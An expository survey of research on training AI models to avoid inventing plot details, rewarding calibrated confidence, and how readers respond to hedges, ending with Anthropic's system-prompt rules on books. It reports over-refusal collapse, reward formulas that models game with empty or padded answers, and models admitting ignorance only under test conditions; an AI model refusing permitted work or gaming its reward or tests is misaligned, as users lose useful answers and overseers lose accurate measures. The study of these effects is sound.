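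Developers could also train a model on the titles. Keeping half of them secret would show whether that had happened, because the model would do better on the public half. Artificial Analysis makes this comparison for AA-Omniscience, and across 86 models the public and private scores differed by only 0.2 points on average.

Short questions don't test which details a model includes in a summary unprompted. For some of the titles, the model should therefore also write two free summaries, one with the scoring rule in its prompt and one with only the request a user would type. Readers would check both claim by claim. If the model admits ignorance with the rule but invents a chapter without it, it has learned to admit ignorance only for the test.

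## Training a model to leave out plot details it does not know

A developer can train a model with the same points that a tester uses to grade it. After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model by training it further on a much smaller set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a question with an answer for the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program gives each one points (the reward), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Either method can teach a model to leave out plot details it does not know or to make them up.

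Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried both in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. In this early experiment, models described the plots of books and films from memory, which is nearly the same task as the one discussed here.

### How true answers can teach a model to guess

The researchers began with short trivia questions from the TriviaQA collection, because short answers are easy to mark right or wrong. For each question, they sampled 12 answers from Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and called the question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They then fine-tuned three copies of the model, each on a different set of answers.

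| Answers in the training examples | What the copy did as new questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| The true answer to every question | Gave more and more wrong answers |
| The true answer to familiar questions, "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones | Wrote "I don't know" more and more often |
| "I don't know" to the same number of questions, chosen at random | Wrote "I don't know" about as often as before |

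The first copy learned to guess even though it was trained only on true answers. Fine-tuning on a familiar question can build on associations the model already has. When a question is unfamiliar, the model has little to build on, but it can still reduce its training error by learning what kind of answer such questions get. The first copy learned that they get a confident name or date, so it gave one whenever a new question was beyond its knowledge. For the same reason, the second copy answered such questions with "I don't know."

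Kang and colleagues showed this fallback with multiple-choice questions. They arranged the training data so that half the answers to unfamiliar questions were B and half were C. On new unfamiliar questions, the model split its guesses between B and C, whatever the right answer was.

Reinforcement learning worked the same way. The researchers gave the model 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. The model learned to guess at unfamiliar questions when "I don't know" also lost 3 points, and to decline them when it lost none, as the break-even rule predicts.

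If this holds for book summaries, an accurate training example can do harm. A developer might train a model on a correct, detailed summary of chapter 7 of Johnson's *To Be a Friend Is Fatal*. A model that has never learned the book will pick up few facts from one example, but it may learn to give detailed answers about unfamiliar chapters. The same summary could be a good example for a model that knows the book.

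### The plot experiment

A plot description contains many facts, and the model may know some of them. Replacing the whole description with "I don't know" would lose those. Writing new descriptions that keep them and leave out the rest would be expensive, because someone would have to find out what the model knows about each title. Kang and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, in four steps:

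1. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 10,000 questions of the form "What is the premise of [title]?", with the first sentence of the Wikipedia article as the answer.
2. They collected sample answers and ran them through FActScore, a program that splits a text into single facts and looks each one up.
3. They trained a reward model on these results. A reward model is a second model that scores answers, and they needed one because FActScore was too slow to run throughout the training.
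4. They trained the first model to earn points from the reward model, with 2 points for each fact scored as true and −3 for each one scored as false.

The reward model also started as Llama 2 7B, so its scores were guesses when it hadn't learned the relevant facts. The researchers expected guesses that were too high to do more harm than guesses that were too low. Suppose a summary includes a made-up character called Susanna. If the reward model puts the chance that she is in the book at 80%, the claim earns 2 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 1 point on average, and training encourages more inventions like her. At 20%, the claim loses 2 points on average, and training discourages such inventions.

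A reward model's scores for unfamiliar claims depend on how such claims were labeled in its training data. The standard reward model was trained on answers from GPT-3.5, which contained many true claims that were unfamiliar to Llama 2. These were marked as true, so the reward model learned to overrate unfamiliar claims. The conservative reward model was trained on Llama 2's own answers. The unfamiliar claims in those answers were usually made up, so most of them were marked as false.

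| Training | True facts, plots | True facts, biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The figures are the average share of facts in an answer that were true. A model could raise this share just by writing less, but the model trained with the conservative method wrote at least as many true facts as the ordinarily fine-tuned one, and far fewer false ones, however familiar the title was.

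The two reward models may also differ partly because the conservative one was trained on the kind of text it would later score, while the standard one was trained on another model's writing. But in separate tests on trivia and multiple-choice questions, changing only the labels on unfamiliar examples was enough to make a reward model score unfamiliar answers too high or too low.

The trained model left out true details as well as false ones when it described the 1987 film *The Whales of August*. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model set the film in "the fictional town of Eastport, Maine" and named the two elderly sisters as Sarah, played by Lillian Gish, and Susanna, played by Bette Davis. After training with the conservative reward model, it wrote that the film "is a story about two elderly sisters living together in Maine". This version omits the fictional town and the name Susanna, which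 was wrong because the character is called Libby. It also omits that Gish plays Sarah and Davis plays her sister, both of which are true.

The shorter answer doesn't show that anything is missing. Someone who hasn't seen the film can't tell whether the model left out the sisters' names to be brief or because it didn't know them. The reward offers no points for writing "I don't know what the sisters are called", so it gives the model no reason to explain.

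The conservatively trained model still made some errors. It described *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show by Jim Henson, as a series of short films, though it correctly mentioned puppets. The ordinarily fine-tuned model described a yellow dog called Sam who lives with a boy named Jimmy.

A chapter summary would be harder than the training answers, which were one sentence long and covered only the premise. A subtitle can sometimes reveal that much. Kang and colleagues also leave open what a model does when it knows only part of a subject, as an assistant probably would with Johnson's book.

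### Rewarding honest confidence

Later methods have the model state how sure it is. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) train a model to give an answer together with a confidence q between 0 and 1. If o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

reward = o − (q − o)²

The first term is the usual point for a right answer. The second is the Brier penalty, which is smallest on average when the stated confidence matches the probability that the answer is right. The researchers call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

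If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model honestly states q = p, the penalty averages p · (1 − p). The average reward is then

p − p · (1 − p) = p²

The expected reward rises with p, the probability that the answer is correct, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence in it. The reward must include both correctness and calibration. A model rewarded for calibration alone learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated but left its accuracy at zero.

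Researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from the prompt in two thirds of the examples, so the model often had to guess. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers left a gap of 37 percentage points between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy. RLCR, which also rewards the model for stating its confidence accurately, reduced the gap to 3 points with almost the same accuracy (62% against 63%).

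Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) derived the same formula differently in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They first put a confidence target in each prompt, varied it between questions, and set the penalty for errors to match. The model hardly responded to the target, and it declined to answer too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty. They then had the model state its own confidence instead, and averaged the points it would earn across all possible targets. If all targets are equally likely, this average is the RLCR reward. A developer can therefore train the model once and choose the target afterward.

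### Confidence inside a long answer

One number for a whole plot summary would tell the reader little, because the model may be sure of Jane's illness and unsure of the apothecary's name. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, train models to write a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. For n sentences, the main part of the reward is

reward = λ · (1/n) · Σᵢ [1 + (fᵢ · log cᵢ + (1 − fᵢ) · log(1 − cᵢ)) / R]

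Here cᵢ is the stated confidence in sentence i, and fᵢ is its accuracy according to a fact-checking model, both rescaled from 0 to 1. The constants λ and R set the scale. For a false sentence, the penalty before scaling is 0.69 at 50% confidence and 2.30 at 90%, and it grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, so this reward penalizes near-certainty about a false sentence much more heavily.

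The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on topics that people had asked chatbots about, then tested it on other collections, including PopQA, which covers films among other subjects. On PopQA, the correlation between the scores and the accuracy of the sentences was 0.05 when they only prompted the model for scores, and 0.63 after training. The calibration gap fell from 24 points to about 5.

The trained model's answers were about as long and as accurate as before, because *LoVeC* doesn't penalize a false sentence that has a low score. The method is almost the reverse of Kang's, since it leaves false details in the text with a warning beside them. A sentence that mixes true and false claims also gets only one score. "Jane falls ill at Netherfield, where Mr. Perry treats her" would be scored as a whole, although only the apothecary's name is wrong.

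Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, have the model score single claims instead. A program drops the claims below a chosen confidence, and the model writes its answer from the rest, with the confidence beside each claim. To make the claims more accurate, they use the reward

reward = Σₖ (zₖ − 0.6)

where zₖ is 1 if claim k is true and 0 if it is false. This is Kang's +2 and −3 divided by five, so the break-even point is again 60%.

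Liu and Wang also tried adding a Brier term to this reward, much as RLCR does. About 95% of the stated confidences then ended up above 0.9. As training made more of the claims true, high confidence in everything became an easy way to score well. Answers also differed so much in what they claimed that differences in calibration had little effect on the reward. The combined formula has a further weakness. With a stated confidence pₖ, each claim earns

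zₖ + 1 − (zₖ − pₖ)² − 0.6

A claim the model knows is false still earns 0.4 points if the model gives it 0% confidence, so the formula rewards padding.

They solved the problem by training for the two goals separately. First they showed the model pairs of answers with the same claims but different confidences, and trained it to prefer the answer whose confidences fit the facts. Then they rewarded it for true claims, without letting this reward affect the confidence numbers. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. AUROC measures how well the confidences separate true claims from false ones, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

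| Test | True claims, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 75%, 90% | 0.59, 0.67 |
| Biographies | 46%, 66% | 0.69, 0.68 |

The original model didn't state confidences, so the researchers calculated its AUROC from token probabilities. The model knew least about the biographies, so those results are probably the best guide to how the training would affect summaries of little-known books. Claims in the biographies became much more accurate, but the confidences were no better at distinguishing true claims from false ones, and the calibration gap grew from 12 points to 19.

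All of this requires checking every claim during training. Wu and colleagues avoided that in mathematics by checking only the final answer. The model gave a confidence for each step, and they combined these into one number for the whole solution. Multiplying the confidences can hide overconfidence in individual steps, because ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, which may be about right for a solution that is probably wrong. Using the lowest confidence instead pushes the model to identify its weakest step, and it separated right steps from wrong ones better (AUROC 0.79, against 0.74 for multiplying and 0.62 before training). This shortcut would not work for a plot summary, because one wrong detail doesn't make the rest false in the way that one wrong step can ruin a proof. A summary that gets the apothecary's name wrong can still be right about Jane's illness.

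Other methods express doubt in words. *LoGU* (2024) trains a model to write hedges directly into its answers, but treats each claim as either certain or uncertain. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) first trains a model to give each sentence a confidence score, then has another model rewrite the answer with hedges that match the scores. A developer can change the style of the hedges without repeating the training.

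In their method, the number should match how consistently the model makes the same claim when it answers again. The model also predicts what share of its numbers will match, and a good answer counts for more in training if that prediction is close:

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

Such an answer's above-average match gets a weight of 1 + Z. The researchers report that this improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning. But if the model repeats an error every time, such as Elizabeth's meeting with Darcy in the grounds, it would have to state the error without a hedge to get a perfect match. The reward also includes terms for accuracy and for calibration against the facts, which should reduce this problem.

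### Whether calibration carries over to new subjects

No developer can check claims about every book, so a model has to apply what it learned about its own reliability to subjects outside its training. Damani and colleagues tested whether a model can do this by giving other kinds of questions to the model they had trained on HotpotQA.

| Questions | Accuracy with RLCR | Calibration gap, rewarding only right answers | Calibration gap, RLCR |
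|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (used in training) | 62% | 37 points | 3 points |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 61% | 38 points | 6 points |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 42% | 60 points | 16 points |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91% | 9 points | 30 points |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12% | 88 points | 34 points |

Calibration carried over well to trivia but only partly to obscure facts. On SimpleQA, the test most like asking about a little-known book, the model was right 12% of the time but may have been as much as 46% confident on average. Its AUROC was 0.60, so its confidence did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, it was right 91% of the time with a 30-point gap between confidence and accuracy, so it was mostly underconfident. The model rewarded only for right answers looks well calibrated on that test because it was nearly always 85% to 100% confident,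 which happened to suit easy questions.

The subject of the training data also matters. When Damani and colleagues trained with RLCR on mathematics instead, the gap on SimpleQA was 54 points. Wu and colleagues trained a smaller model on mathematics and reduced its SimpleQA gap from 82 points to 46, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's but well above GPT-5's gap of 10. *CALIBER* (2026) similarly reports that calibration learned from mathematics carries over to TriviaQA and GPQA, and it treats SimpleQA separately as a more extreme change of subject.

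Reading confidence from a model's internal activity doesn't get around the problem, because such signals did not carry over reliably between factual recall, logic and mathematics in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026). *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning can erode a model's ability to decline to answer, and that a model trained to decline in one domain often fails to do so in others.

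*LoVeC* had the best results on new collections. Its training and test questions were all requests for a factual description of something, which suggests that a developer who wants calibrated book summaries should train on book summaries. None of these tests included questions about the chapters of a book.

### When training makes a model too cautious

Training against errors can also make a model decline to answer questions about books it knows well. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied rewards that penalize wrong answers and give 0 for declining. By the break-even rule, a model should decline only when answering would score below 0 on average. They showed that training can instead lead a model to decline almost every question.

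This can happen if the training questions are hard enough that answering all of them would lose points. The model then loses less by answering less often, and the change can spread from the hard questions to the easy ones. If the model answers with probability a, each step of training changes its tendency to answer by an amount proportional to

a · (1 − a)

At a = 0.5 this is 0.25, but at a = 0.001 it is about 0.001. Once the model has nearly stopped answering, it almost never earns the points that would train it to answer again. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but the penalty's effect is proportional to the same quantity, so it fades too. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero toward zero, which looks like progress.

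The researchers tested this on trivia questions with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They set aside 500 questions that it answered correctly at least 94% of the time when it had to answer. In all three runs, the typical probability that it would choose to answer one of these questions fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers removed the rewards from the hard questions and left everything else the same, the model kept answering. A 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten steps, and began to recover only after more than 6,000.

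A collection of book titles could easily meet the condition, because most books have few readers. A model trained to decline questions about obscure novels might also decline to summarize *Pride and Prejudice*. But the researchers designed their mixture of questions to cause the collapse, and their model had to use its first word to either answer or decline. Kang's model could leave out individual details, which may be why it kept so many true facts.

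Rewarding a model for refusing can make it refuse too often. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes training search agents, which look up information before they answer. When the researchers trained the agents from scratch with a reward of only 0.05 for refusing, the agents refused 99.9% of the time. When the agents had some supervised training first, a larger reward for refusing made their answers more precise, but they answered far fewer questions correctly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), however, presents adjusting the size of this reward as an effective way to balance accuracy against hallucination. Adjusting the reward may work well on some mixtures of questions and very badly on others.

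Che and colleagues recommend that the model answer every question during training and state its confidence. A program can then withhold uncertain answers when people use the model. Their reward resembles RLCR's, but counts a right answer double:

reward = 2 · o + 1 − (q − o)²

The extra weight matters for hard questions. Under RLCR the average reward is p², where p is the chance of a right answer, so raising p from 0 to 10% adds only 0.01 points, compared with 0.11 under the new reward. With this method, the share of questions that the small model answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

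A direct comparison also favors waiting until after training to decide which answers to withhold. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models only to answer correctly, estimated the confidence of each answer from the models' internal activity, and withheld the least certain ones. They compared these models with ones trained to decline, at the same share of questions answered. The models trained only to answer had an average error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than the best of the three rival methods and 9.4 points lower than the worst. The advantage over the best rival is slight, since they had a lower error rate in only 17 of 27 comparisons.

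They also found that the best rival, TruthRL, was no better at identifying questions to decline than a method that sampled several answers from the original model and declined when they disagreed. The original model would have answered 84.3% of TruthRL's declined questions incorrectly, compared with 84.6% for the sampling method. TruthRL made fewer errors mainly because its training had improved its answers.

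Models can also decline too rarely. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested leading models of the time with instructions that allowed them to decline and warned of severe penalties for errors. They typically declined less than 1% of the time, although more than 10% of their answers were wrong. Some newer models, such as Gemini 4 Carbon, decline much more readily.

A developer who applies the cutoff after training could also set it higher for quotations than for plot details, and change either figure without retraining the model. The program would have a list of the claims it removed, which the assistant could use to add "I'm not sure of the apothecary's name" to its summary of chapter 7. Kang's description of *The Whales of August* has no sentence of this kind.

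## How readers take an assistant's expressions of doubt

A developer can train a model to hedge claims it is unsure of, but the hedges help only if they change what readers believe. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from experiments in which people read an AI's answer to a factual question, then judged it or gave their own answer. None of these experiments used book summaries.

### What readers think a model knows

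In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) first tested answers with no added hedges. They showed 122 people a model's answers to multiple-choice exam questions or trivia, each with the model's explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They also calculated the model's confidence from its token probabilities, which the participants never saw.

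The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. The readers' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60. The models' confidence therefore contained information about their reliability that the explanations didn't convey to readers.

Readers also overestimated how often the multiple-choice answers were right. Steyvers and colleagues had deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 55% of them right. Readers accustomed to a more accurate assistant would guess higher. That explains some of the overestimate, but not why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

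In a second experiment, 179 other people saw explanations in nine versions, which combined three levels of confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") with three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for the long explanations, 34 for the short ones and about 9 for those with no reasons. Readers' estimates of the chance that an answer was right rose with each step in stated confidence and with length, although the long explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Length may mislead readers of book summaries too, since a model can easily write a long summary of a chapter whose contents it has invented.

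The wording in this experiment was unrelated to the model's real confidence. To see what honest wording would do, the researchers kept only the estimates where the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low model confidence. In this subset, readers' estimates were closer to the model's true accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But the readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They went along with the model 82% of the time, and when they changed its answer they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model. They could tell from a hedge that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know enough to find a better one.

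### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

Hedges may do more good when readers can look things up. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. In two groups, half of the AI's answers opened with an expression of doubt, which was first-person in one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonal in the other (such as "It's not clear, but it seems").

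| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person doubt significantly lowered agreement and raised accuracy, while the effects of impersonal doubt could have been chance. This is only weak evidence that first-person doubt works better, because the two groups did not differ significantly on either measure. People in the impersonal group agreed with 71% of the doubtful answers and 85% of the others, so impersonal doubt had an effect too.

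When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, 21% of readers attributed it to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% when the wording was impersonal. Readers of the impersonal wording more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. This favors the first person in book summaries, because "I don't know what happens in chapter 7" can only refer to the assistant, but "It's not clear what happens in chapter 7" could suggest that the author left the chapter ambiguous.

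First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system. They rated their willingness at 2.91 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 when the system expressed no doubt. But the researchers assigned the hedges at random, so they appeared on right answers as often as on wrong ones. Readers might be more forgiving of an assistant that hedged more often when it was wrong.

Small differences in wording can also matter. In a simulated trivia task reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 88% for "I'm sure it's". An assistant that switched between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" for variety might unintentionally change how much readers relied on it.

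### Percentages and highlighted words

Readers disagree about what a confidence percentage measures, even though numbers look more exact than words. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight AI users about labels such as "85% confidence". Some took the number as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. A percentage on a whole book summary would be even more ambiguous, because "80%" could mean that one claim in five is false or that there is a 20% chance the assistant has the wrong book.

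Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Readers rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 out of 5, and those marked as low confidence at 3.62, so the average reader thought even a low-confidence answer was more accurate than not. Once readers learned whether the answer was right, trust fell more among those who had seen a high-confidence mark. The researchers suggest that people judge confident errors especially harshly. Each participant saw only one exchange and had nothing at stake, so the marks could have larger effects in real use.

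One of the interviewees wanted the AI to highlight the parts that needed checking. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested a similar idea with 192 people and eight medical questions. The AI answered half of the questions wrongly. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The other groups saw a score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on words the model had given a low probability.

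None of the three formats made people's answers more accurate. Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, and the increase was about the same whether the AI was right or wrong. When people saw scores for each step, they opened a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% when they saw no scores, and they also searched the web less often. The detail in the diagram may have made people feel that the answer had already been checked.

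These results are evidence against marking every claim, but they are not conclusive. The scores came from methods that often assign high confidence to wrong answers, and a word can have a low probability merely because the model could have phrased the same fact differently. The experiment also did not test sentences such as "I'm guessing the uncle's name", which would be easier to understand than words marked in red.

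Highlighting can also mislead readers. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring the uncertainty of short stretches of text, warns that readers may assume someone has checked everything without a highlight. This is most dangerous for errors that consistency checks miss, such as the one about Elizabeth's meeting with Darcy in the grounds.

Earlier results were more favorable. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), all six ways of displaying factuality scores raised readers' trust in the model. Trust rose among people who had first thought the answer inaccurate and fell among those who had thought it accurate, especially when scores were attached to single phrases. This could be a sensible correction, but it could also be partly a statistical effect, since people who give an extreme first rating tend to give a more moderate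 second one.

### The dispute over general warnings

A line such as "AI can make mistakes" is easy to add because it is true of every answer, and the developer does not need to know which claims are doubtful. But since it is the same on every answer, readers can't use it to tell that a summary of *Pride and Prejudice* is more reliable than one of Johnson's *To Be a Friend Is Fatal*. *U-Lens* (2026), a study of long AI answers, describes readers as having to locate uncertainty, evaluate it and respond to it. A general warning does not help them locate it.

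The best evidence for such warnings comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024). They had 400 people answer two logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. The participants answered each question alone, then saw good or bad advice from GPT-4o and answered again. For some, all the advice ended with the same reminder to verify it. Others saw advice with uncertain words highlighted, or advice that left them to work out the final answer.

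The researchers measured whether people followed good advice more often than bad:

ratio = (share of good advice followed) / (share of bad advice followed)

The score is the share of good advice a person followed divided by the share of bad advice they followed, counting only cases in which the advice differed from their first answer. Someone who followed 60% of the good advice and 40% of the bad would score 1.5, and someone who could not tell them apart would score 1. Only the reminder improved this ratio significantly, and it did so on the logic questions but not on the jars.

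*Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) also supports general warnings. In its experiment, a warning made people rate hallucinated texts as less accurate but did not lower their ratings of genuine texts, which critics of general warnings had feared it would do.

An identical warning on every text probably helps people separate good texts from bad by making them read more carefully. This works if the text contains errors that a careful reader can find. A person can find the flaw in a logical argument by thinking about it, but cannot count the beans in a jar when some are hidden behind others. This would explain why the warning worked on the logic task but not the bean-counting task, although Bo and colleagues did not test that explanation. Judging a summary of an unread book is more like counting the beans, because readers have nothing to compare an invented chapter with, however carefully they read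 it.

The effect may also wear off. Bo and colleagues showed participants the reminder only four times, and they caution that people learn to ignore a warning that is always there. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) raises the further worry that some readers take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trust the text more. The study surveyed only 52 people, and its main measure looks unreliable. People who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence on them at an average of 3.12 out of 5, nearly as high as the averages of 3.23 to 3.40 among those who had seen one.

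### One request, four answers

Suppose a user asks what happens in chapter 7 of *The Varna Ledger*, an imaginary novel. The assistant has learned from reviews that Ivana, a customs clerk, finds her dead father's name in a smuggler's ledger, but it knows nothing about individual chapters. In the novel, she finds the ledger in chapter 2 and questions her brother about it in chapter 7. The assistant could answer in four ways.

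| Format | Answer |
|---|---|
| Full summary with a warning | "In chapter 7, Ivana finds her father's name in a smuggler's ledger. Her uncle Stoyan burns it and sends her to Istanbul. AI can make mistakes, so check important details." |
| Refusal | "I can't summarize that chapter." |
| Only what it knows | "Ivana, a customs clerk, finds her dead father's name in a smuggler's ledger. I don't know what happens in chapter 7." |
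| Firm parts and guesses | "Ivana, a customs clerk, finds her dead father's name in a smuggler's ledger. I'm sure of that. The rest is a guess: she may find it around chapter 7 and then confront a relative." |

The full summary's warning applies equally to the real ledger and the invented Uncle Stoyan, so the reader would have to check everything. The reader will probably believe most of the summary instead. Kim and colleagues' participants agreed with four in five answers that expressed no doubt, even though half of those answers were wrong and participants could check them on the web. An actual summary would also be much longer than this one, and the extra length would make it more convincing if Steyvers and colleagues' result for explanations holds for summaries.

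The refusal creates no false beliefs about the plot and gives the reader a reason to look elsewhere. But it omits the premise, which the assistant knew, and doesn't explain why the assistant refused, so the reader can't tell whether it doesn't remember the chapter or has a rule against summarizing it. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were slightly less satisfied overall with an AI that occasionally refused than with one that never did, even when it explained its refusals. They also did not seem to take refusals as a sign of caution, so the reader may not credit the assistant for declining. But satisfaction is a poor measure of answer quality here, because a reader who can't recognize an invented chapter has no reason to be dissatisfied with it.

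With the third answer, the reader can use the premise and knows what to look for elsewhere. The first-person wording should help the reader see that the gap is in the assistant's knowledge. The answer is also short, so its length doesn't make it seem more credible. But it leaves out the guess about a relative, which is correct and could have helped someone trying to remember a book they read years ago. The experiments on hedges and highlights compared ways of presenting an answer, not a partial answer with a full one, so the case for this format is mostly inference.

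The fourth answer offers the reader the most. The reader can use the premise as it stands and check the guesses in the book. If the trivia results carry over, most readers will accept what follows "I'm sure" and few will rely on what follows "a guess". That works well here, because one guess is right and the other is wrong. But the same wording would do harm if the assistant were sure of something false, because readers would have less reason to check it.

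The drawbacks of hedging each claim grow with the length of the summary. Twenty hedged claims would be tiresome to read, and readers might rely on the hedges instead of checking the claims, as they seem to have done with scores for each reasoning step. Putting the firm claims in one paragraph and the guesses in another would avoid most of the repetition, but some of the firm claims could still be wrong.

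It is uncertain how far these findings apply to real summaries. Steyvers and colleagues say their results may not extend to longer, open-ended questions, and Kim and colleagues say theirs may not extend to tasks more complex than answering yes or no. A summary mixes true and false claims in one story, and a reader may later remember Uncle Stoyan but forget the hedge. Researchers could test this by giving each of the four answers to people who haven't read the book, then asking them a week later what happens in chapter 7 and how sure they are.

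## What AI companies tell their assistants to do

Instructions that few users read partly determine which of these four answers a user gets. In the Claude app, Anthropic puts a long text called the system prompt before the first message of each chat. It gives the model the date and describes how to behave. Anthropic publishes the main part of each prompt and keeps the old versions online, so anyone can trace how its rules on books and citations have changed. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish longer documents, called the constitution and the Model Spec respectively, about how their models should act in general.

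### A warning that Anthropic dropped in 2025

The earliest prompts in Anthropic's archive, *System Prompts* (2026), date from July 12, 2024, and differ across three Claude models. If asked about a subject so obscure that information on it was "unlikely to be found more than once or twice on the internet", Sonnet 3.5 had to end its answer with a reminder that it might "hallucinate". Whenever it mentioned a particular article, paper or book, it also had to warn that it might hallucinate citations and ask the user to double-check them. Opus 3 had to give the reminder only if its answer contained a lot of precise information about something obscure, and it had no rule on citations. Haiku 3 had neither rule. The warnings may be older than the archive.

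Sonnet's two rules worked badly for book summaries. A commercially published book like Johnson's *To Be a Friend Is Fatal* appears on the internet far more than twice, so the reminder about obscure subjects would not have covered it. The citation rule was too broad because it applied the same warning to a mention of *Pride and Prejudice* as to an invented reference. Opus 3's rule was better targeted because it took account of how precise the answer was.

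Anthropic changed both rules for Sonnet 3.7 on February 24, 2025. The reminder now covered very recent events and research too. When a user asked about books or papers on a niche topic, Claude had to describe the topic without citing particular works and explain that it couldn't share that information without a search tool or database. This rule would prevent false references rather than just warn about them, but it would also block correct ones.

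Both rules were missing from the May 22, 2025 prompt for Sonnet 4 and from the prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic published that autumn. The archive doesn't include a reason. Web search is a likely reason, because Claude was getting a search feature at about that time, and the old wording had Claude tell users that it had no access to search. But Sonnet 4.5's prompt instructed the model to search for events after its knowledge cutoff, which a question about a book from 2013 would not trigger.

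By June 2026, Anthropic had brought back a rule about uncertain memory. Its prompt for Fable 5 told Claude to say so if it was not certain that something it recalled was true, and to suggest turning on web search. The Fable 5.1 prompt of September 1 goes further. Anthropic wants Claude to flag any name, figure or fact it cannot verify "when it states it", and to say that it doesn't know if it has no real basis for one. This puts the warning beside the claim, whereas in 2024 it came at the end of the answer, after the reader had taken in the invented details.

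### The rules in the 2026 prompts

Fable 5.1's prompt has several other rules that affect requests about books. The table compares the prompt with that of Fable 5.1's predecessor and with the November 9 version in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026).

| Rule | Fable 5, June | Fable 5.1, September | Opus 5, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't reproduce passages from books | No | Yes | No |
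| Decline if unsure of a work's date | No | Yes | No |
| Keep caveats brief | No | Yes | Yes |
| Check whether a file is really there | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Say when a memory is uncertain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Say "I don't know" instead of guessing at a name or fact | No | Yes | No |

Claude may not reproduce any part of a book or article, and should offer to describe or analyze the work instead. After one refusal, it must also refuse narrower or reworded versions of the request for the rest of the conversation. Song lyrics and poems first published before 1929 are exempt. Claude must judge the date from its own knowledge, ignore what the user says about it, and decline if it is unsure.

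Read literally, the exemption does not cover prose, so Claude may recite a Keats ode but not the first sentence of *Pride and Prejudice*. The omission is probably an oversight, because the next paragraph, on drawings, allows works in the public domain. The cutoff is cautious, since US copyright has now also expired on works published in 1929 and 1930.

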